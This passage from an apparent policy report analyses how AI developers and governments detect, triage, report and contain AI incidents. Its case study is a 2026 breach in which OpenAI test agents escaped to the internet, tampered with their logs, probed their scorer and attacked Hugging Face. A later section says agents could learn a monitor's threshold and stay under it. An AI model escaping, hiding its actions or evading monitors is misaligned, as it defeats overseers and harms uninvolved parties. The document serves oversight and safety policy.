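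A company that wants to avoid panic may require more evidence or more approvals before anyone can stop a system. Each requirement prevents some needless stops, but it also gives someone another chance to dismiss a real danger.

The hypothetical company's figures show how this can go wrong. Suppose its log check is instant and free, and a manager must also approve each stop. The manager approves 80% of justified stops and 20% of needless ones.

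| What staff need before isolating a server | Dangers missed, out of 100 | Needless stops in a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flag | 5 | 1,998 | $22 million |
| A flag and a positive log check | 10 | 200 | $7 million |
| A flag, a positive log check and a manager's approval | 28 | 40 | $14 million |

The log check doubles the number of misses but is well worth having because it prevents about 1,800 needless stops. Also requiring the manager's approval prevents only 160 more and almost triples the misses. The company would do better to let engineers isolate a server on their own authority and to require the manager's approval only for a wider shutdown.

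Some measures, such as passing on earlier observations, reduce misses without changing anyone's attitude to risk. Suppose the June responders thought there was a 5% chance that the run would cause harm outside the company, and that an escape like the one in May, when agents reached the internet, was four times as likely before a harmful run as before a harmless one. Learning of the May escape would then have raised their estimate to about 17%. That is above even the 13% threshold that counts only OpenAI's own losses, so the information could have changed their decision.

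If its teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of its most serious alerts is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. The run in June should have stopped under this rule, because the responders had established that the alert was correct. The rule will cause some needless pauses, which is reasonable if a pause loses only a few hours of computing. But people still have to follow it, and in September a run continued for two and a half hours after someone had acknowledged the alert.

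### Judging after the outcome is known

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* makes the warnings look clearer than they were, and its headline is stronger than OpenAI's report supports. OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which might not have prevented the breach. The company did respond on 5 July, and the breach still happened. The article also says that OpenAI "knew in late May" about the internet access, but OpenAI reported only that one internal team knew.

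Once people know how something ended, they think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They gave another group the same evidence, added that a flood had happened, and asked whether the city had been negligent not to pay. In the first group, 24% thought the precaution was necessary, while 57% of the second group thought the city had been negligent.

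Outsiders also hear mainly about warnings, such as the two employees' emails, that came before a disaster, because reporters seldom write about those that came to nothing. OpenAI's staff may have let hundreds of other odd test runs continue without harm, in which case their judgement was usually right. To judge the June decision fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts the staff had seen and how many had turned out to matter.

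OpenAI prefaced its admission with "with the benefit of hindsight", but some of the evidence was available beforehand. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already led researchers at Epoch AI to expect models capable of such an attack. No one could have predicted from this evidence that this particular run would escape, but the staff could not reasonably assume the agents were too weak to do serious damage.

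OpenAI's claims about its new safeguards need the same caution. It says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But it tested this on an incident it already understood. Its report also omits how many false alarms the monitor raises, which matters because a monitor that flagged every run would also have caught this one.

Overreactions are just as hard to judge afterwards. If the on-call staff had halted the June run, the agents might never have reached Hugging Face, and nobody would have known what the halt had prevented. A manager might have seen only a delayed test and a network scan with an innocent explanation. Near misses can have the opposite effect and make a risky decision look sound. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, people judged a manager whose project escaped failure by luck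 about as favourably as one whose project simply succeeded.

Responders can help with both problems by writing a short note, before anyone knows the outcome, that records what they know, how likely they think serious harm is, and why they are stopping or continuing. OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons from 27 June, so outsiders cannot tell whether the staff made a careless decision or a defensible one that turned out badly.

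## Reporting rules and response plans

Outsiders can't learn from a company's notes on why it stopped or continued a run if they never see them. Legislators have begun to require developers to report serious AI incidents, and researchers have proposed plans for responding to those reports. Reports from many companies show how often a kind of signal has meant real danger, which helps responders interpret the next one. Responders can then use thresholds and graded plans to decide what to do. When a service disappears, a prompt notice gives customers or foreign governments more reliable information than rumour.

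### What the laws require

The EU AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. *Article 55* applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which are classed under the Act as having "systemic risk". *Article 73* applies to AI systems in high-risk uses, such as recruitment.

The main US examples of reporting rules are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both apply to developers of "frontier" models, meaning those that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Counsel Stack reproduces SB 53's reporting section, and a law firm summarises the RAISE Act in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

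| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident with a systemic-risk model | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for the widest harms | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | In force since August 2026, but with little yet to apply to |
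| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident", or a reasonable belief that one has happened | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, plus the police or a safety agency in the 24-hour cases | Signed, in force from 1 January 2027 |

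The duty to report under Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, before the rules that define the high-risk systems it covers. An amending law published on EUR-Lex in July had postponed those rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but the postponement does not mention Article 73. Few companies are likely to report under it until those rules apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same law sends some reports straight to the AI Office, including those on systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

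Several details should make it easier to report early. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report. California lets a developer amend its report as it learns more, and exempts the reports from its public-records law. Article 55 sets no number of days, but a voluntary EU code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should reassure some of the lawyers who would otherwise advise silence.

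### Models that never reach the market

EU law mostly concerns models that a company has "placed on the market", but the most capable models stay inside the company for months before release. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer can also place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. Purely internal use is exempt, except for models with systemic risk. The law therefore probably covers a powerful model that a developer's European staff use every day, but probably not a research model that the developer is still testing on computers in another country.

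The Hugging Face breach may have fallen on both sides of that line. KQED reported that OpenAI attributed it to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model OpenAI had not yet released.

The American laws cover internal models. California asks whether an incident involved internal use, and New York will require large developers to send quarterly summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the laws' definitions of an incident leave a gap. In New York, stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The main exception to the harm requirement is a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. California's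 definitions are similar but exclude deception during a test designed to provoke it.

Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face breach, and no published estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. The agents tried to tamper with their logs, which might count as deception, but lawyers could dispute whether this showed a catastrophic risk and whether a hacking test was designed to provoke it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) treats the breach as outside SB 53. LawAI, a legal research institute, finds it "far from clear" whether any state reporting law required disclosure. This seems the safer reading.

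SB 53 would have added little in July, even if it applied. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, two weeks before a 15-day deadline would have expired. A duty to report the agents' first escape, which happened around 26 May, could have mattered much more. With the same deadline, the report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But that escape had harmed nobody, and no binding AI law requires developers to report near misses.

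OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the breach it asked California in August to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that failing to cover such a hack was a mistake. California's governor had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

### Near misses and base rates

The aviation industry began collecting reports of near misses after a crash that such a report might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning to other airlines.

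The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) so that people don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them. NASA's analysts may phone with questions before removing the names. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and its analysts send out alerts about urgent hazards.

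A similar system for AI could supply the base rates that responders lack. Suppose developers have seen 400 cases of a test agent scanning an internal network, and in eight of them the agent went on to reach outside systems. The next engineer who sees such a scan can start from a 2% chance of serious trouble instead of a guess.

Voluntary reports can distort that figure. If developers report all eight serious cases but only a quarter of the harmless ones, the share of serious cases looks like 7.5%. If they hide serious cases out of embarrassment, it looks too low. NASA warns that its reports can't show how common an event is, only that it happened at least as often as it was reported. But a rough figure may be enough. With the hypothetical numbers used earlier for OpenAI's June run, halting was worthwhile above about 1% if staff counted everyone's losses, so 2% and 7.5% lead to the same decision.

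To get true rates of particular events, NASA telephoned about 24,000 pilots between 2001 and 2004 and asked how often they had experienced them. Although NASA ran the best-known confidential reporting system, in 2007 it refused to give the survey results to the Associated Press, partly because it feared they might damage public confidence in airlines. It released much of the data after an outcry.

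AI has no equivalent public record. The AI Incident Database lists the Hugging Face breach as incident 1604 and links it to 12 reports, mainly news stories and company statements. A database that depends on such material will miss most events that companies don't disclose, such as the May escape, which became public only in August. California must publish an anonymised summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. The summary may contain little because the definition of an incident is so narrow.

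### Whether fast reports create noise

A company that can be fined for failing to report an incident has a reason to report ones that don't matter. In 2018, European data-protection law began to require organisations to report many breaches of personal data within 72 hours. The British regulator's helpline was soon taking about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the organisation decided after talking to an official that it had nothing to report.

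American financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year. The economist Előd Takáts has argued, using a formal model, that higher fines can make such reports less useful, because banks respond by reporting nearly everything and investigators can no longer tell what the banks found suspicious.

The AI laws are unlikely to cause excessive reporting soon. Few companies train models large enough to be covered, and the definitions of a reportable incident exclude nearly all anomalies. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for a developer with revenue above $500 million. If legislators extended the reporting duty to every anomaly, unimportant reports would become a serious problem. It would be better to require reports only for serious incidents, including escapes that harm nobody,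 and to collect lesser near misses through a confidential voluntary system.

A fast report can also cause premature alarm if readers mistake a suspicion for a finding, as happened with the Illinois water pump. A longer deadline would reduce this risk but leave other potential victims uninformed for longer. A better remedy is for the first report to separate what staff have observed from what they suspect, as Hugging Face's first announcement largely did.

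### Eight questions for a triage officer

Whoever receives a report has to decide whether to pass it on. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a sequence of eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. It has three possible results: "escalate" means that governments need to coordinate, "alert" that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" that no international response is needed. ("Escalate" here means passing a matter upwards, as security staff use the word.)

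The Hugging Face breach is a good test because *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first publicly verified case of AI models independently carrying out a complete attack on an uninvolved party. The answers below are one reading of the facts that have since become public.

| Criterion | Question | Answer for the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help to cause it? | Yes |
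| 2 | Does a legal exclusion apply, such as one for military systems? | No |
| 3 | Did it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights or loss of the developer's control? | Arguable |
| 4 | Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? | Yes, with the escapes in May and early July |
| 5a | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred? | Yes, a break-in and stolen credentials |
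| 5b | Was the harm severe or catastrophic? | Probably not |
| 6 | Does containing it need international coordination? | Probably not, since the two companies contained it |
| 7 | Did permanent damage in one country affect others? | None is known |
| 8 | Did a near miss reveal a weakness that others may share? | Yes, because other developers run similar tests |

The result depends on the third criterion. OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing but could stop them once it tried. If that counts as losing control, the breach is classed as "escalate", whatever harm it did. If not, the eighth criterion makes it an "alert". Gomez and colleagues found a similar problem in their own tests, because a trigger works only if people have agreed on its terms and somebody has the data to apply it. On 16 July, for example, nobody outside OpenAI could have answered the fourth question.

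The criteria exclude intent by design because investigators can rarely establish it early on. International health rules likewise require a country to report a smallpox case whether the outbreak is natural or deliberate. Under these criteria, Hugging Face's first announcement could have justified an alert before anyone knew who was to blame.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten recorded incidents and got five escalations, two alerts and three discards. They conclude that existing laws are likely to miss a lot, because most triggers require harm to have already occurred and treat each incident separately. EU financial rules, by contrast, require firms to count computer failures with a shared cause together. A similar rule would have required OpenAI to consider its escapes together.

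Gomez and colleagues included no harmless anomalies in their test, so the results give some evidence about misses but none about false alarms. They also applied the criteria themselves, and other people might have answered differently.

### Officials without thresholds

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes what happened when senior officials had no such criteria. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, and ran one in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download,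 with few safeguards, so the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one developer.

The officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had no agreed point at which a run of cyberattacks became a national crisis, much as the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises had no agreed way to act without an identified culprit. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its model, and had no prior assessment of which essential services were most exposed. They had a reason unrelated to the evidence to call the crisis routine, because acting against FlowGPT would have meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product.

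They thought specific advice to the most exposed organisations was more useful than broad warnings or silence, and they wanted thresholds agreed in advance. This is sensible, but RAND Europe did not run the scenario with a group that already had thresholds, so nobody knows how much time thresholds would save. Some of the debate was probably necessary, since ministers should understand an attack before they shut anything down. Agreed thresholds would mainly save ministers from having to define "crisis" during the attack.

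### Matching the response to the danger

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out three classes of response to catastrophic loss of control:

- Class 0 disrupts no more than a single data centre, for instance by isolating a system.
- Class 1 restricts networks, cloud regions or robots more widely.
- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power, which would probably harm billions of people, and is meant only for preventing something even worse.

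Each class has two versions. When AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which trip automatically and are easy to reset. When an AI is working against its operators, he recommends steps that are authorised by increasingly senior people and stay in force until someone verifies that the threat is gone. He generally advises against automatic triggers for Class 2 because of the damage a false alarm would do.

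Choosing a response is difficult because responders have to know which kind of incident they face. Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover detection and verification, yet a Class 2 response requires "extremely high-confidence verification", which he accepts people may not get quickly. At the lower levels, an engineer can avoid the problem by starting with an action that suits either kind of incident, such as isolating a server. No comparable action exists at the top level, so uncertainty there is a strong reason not to act.

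In RAND's 2025 proposals, Somani and colleagues call for developers to write escalation protocols, rehearse them and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also want governments to consider compulsory reporting and to protect employees who disclose risks. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes regular drills and a government hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. Federal guidance was still at an early stage in May 2026, when Raunak and Cihon described recommendations on misuse and malfunction that NIST planned to write.

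The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* comes closer to a set of triggers, with warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 4 includes evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm, so the Hugging Face breach arguably reaches it. Under Gruetzemacher's classification, the same breach would need only a Class 0 response, because OpenAI could stop its agents without outside help. Both ratings are reasonable, since the warning level reflects how strong the evidence of a problem is, while the response class reflects how much disruption is needed to contain it. But an official who heard only "level 4" might order a far more disruptive response than the incident required.

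### A graded plan for one company

The hypothetical company with 100,000 anomalies a year could put these ideas into a plan like the one below. The review times are illustrative.

| Step | What staff do | Who decides | First review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Copy logs and memory to storage the agent can't reach | Duty engineer | At the next change of shift |
| Restrict access | Cancel the agent's credentials and block its internet access | Duty engineer | After 30 minutes |
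| Isolate | Cut the server off from every network but leave it powered | Duty engineer, who then tells the incident lead | After 2 hours |
| Stop | Halt the run or, if necessary, the whole service | Incident lead for a run, a named executive for the service | After 12 hours |
| Restart | Restore a small part first, with extra monitoring | A named manager who is not responsible for the release date | After 24 hours of normal running |

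Staff can take the steps out of order. If an agent is doing serious damage, the engineer should isolate the server at once and copy the evidence afterwards, which is possible because the server stays powered on. The engineer needs no approval for the first three steps because they cause little disruption and are easy to undo. Every decision-maker also needs a deputy who can act when they can't be reached, such as during a flight.

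At the review, staff first check that the step worked, which nobody seems to have done promptly when OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September. They then decide whether the step is still needed or should go further. If nobody attends, an isolated server should stay isolated and the decision should pass to someone more senior. A government order that affects the public should instead lapse unless officials renew it with reasons, but the June 2026 order had no end date.

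Whoever orders a stop should write down at the time what would justify a restart. A written condition such as "we can explain why the agents were looking for a way out" might have delayed OpenAI's restart on 7 July. Gruetzemacher argues that in larger incidents, too, lifting containment before removing the threat puts everyone back where they started. He suggests first bringing systems back in a restricted "safe mode".

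The plan should also fit the reporting laws. Until a company has told the authorities, Article 73 bars it from investigating in a way that alters the system and so might affect later findings about the cause. Isolating a server is unlikely to break this rule, but wiping and rebuilding it might.

### Telling other governments

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or "other unexplained" incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. They also agreed to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if either could create such a risk. For urgent messages they would use the hotline they had set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

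The hotline had already proved useful during the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, apparently by mistake. The United States sent aircraft from a carrier towards the ship, and Soviet forces in the area could have taken them for an intervention in the war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that the aircraft were only going to investigate, so that the Soviets would not have to guess their purpose.

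The agreement did not prevent every misunderstanding. After news of the November 1979 false alarm leaked, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter of a "tremendous danger". The duty to report unidentified objects did not clearly apply, because the missiles existed only in test data. A notice also doesn't help if it never reaches the radar crew, as happened with Norway's in 1995.

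Governments have some channels they could use to communicate about an AI incident in 2026. Within the EU, Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, although few reports will reach those authorities while the high-risk rules are on hold. Since 2024 the United Nations has kept a directory of officials whom governments can contact about cyber incidents, and an AI incident may well look like one at first. The United States also has direct lines to Russia and China for military crises. Governments may have private arrangements for AI as well. But the officials in RAND Europe's exercises found international negotiations too slow for the crisis and wanted frameworks they could activate quickly.

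The 1971 agreement dealt with missiles that governments controlled. Private companies run most AI agents, so under an AI version of the agreement, a government could pass on only what those companies had told it. In early July 2026, American officials could not have warned anyone about OpenAI's agents unless OpenAI had warned them first. Domestic reporting rules therefore have to come before a useful hotline, or at least alongside it.

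The message should stick to facts, because countries grade incidents differently. China's emergency guidelines for generative AI, for instance, have four severity levels, according to Zhang and colleagues. A government could say which services had stopped, who had ordered the shutdown and whether its own users had lost access too. In the invented port shutdown, knowing that the government's own users had also lost access would have made a blockade seem much less likely. A hostile government could still lie, but a claim about which ports have lost service is easy to check.

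### Objections to fixed thresholds

A company can game a fixed reporting threshold by splitting one incident into several small ones, or by putting off the conclusion that starts the reporting period. New York's law addresses the delay by starting the period when a developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A rule that adds up related incidents would address splitting. Regulators could also inspect a sample of the incidents that a company recorded as just below the threshold.

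An agent might learn a monitor's threshold and stay under it, just as OpenAI's agents tried to learn how their scorer worked. Outsiders could also set off alarms on purpose to make a competitor's service shut down. The legal thresholds have to be public, but companies should keep the technical ones secret and change them from time to time.

The second objection is that thresholds will trigger drastic action by mistake. How much this matters depends on the action. The hypothetical company has 1,998 false alarms a year. If each one automatically isolated a server for an hour, at $1,000 a time, the mistakes would cost about $2 million a year. If each one shut down the whole service, at $200,000 a time, they would cost about $400 million. A threshold can therefore isolate a server automatically, but for a full shutdown it should only alert the person who decides whether to shut down.

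The objection about new kinds of failure is the hardest to answer, because people can only list triggers they can imagine. The message board that OpenAI's agents improvised would probably not have been on anyone's list in early 2026. A plan can partly address this by making the lack of an explanation a trigger, as the 1971 agreement did with the word "unexplained". OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for disproving a serious alert works in a similar way. Such a rule suits only the steps in a plan that cause little disruption. The rule still fails when people think they have an explanation, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June, so the duty engineer needs the authority to go beyond the plan when the official explanation doesn't seem to fit.
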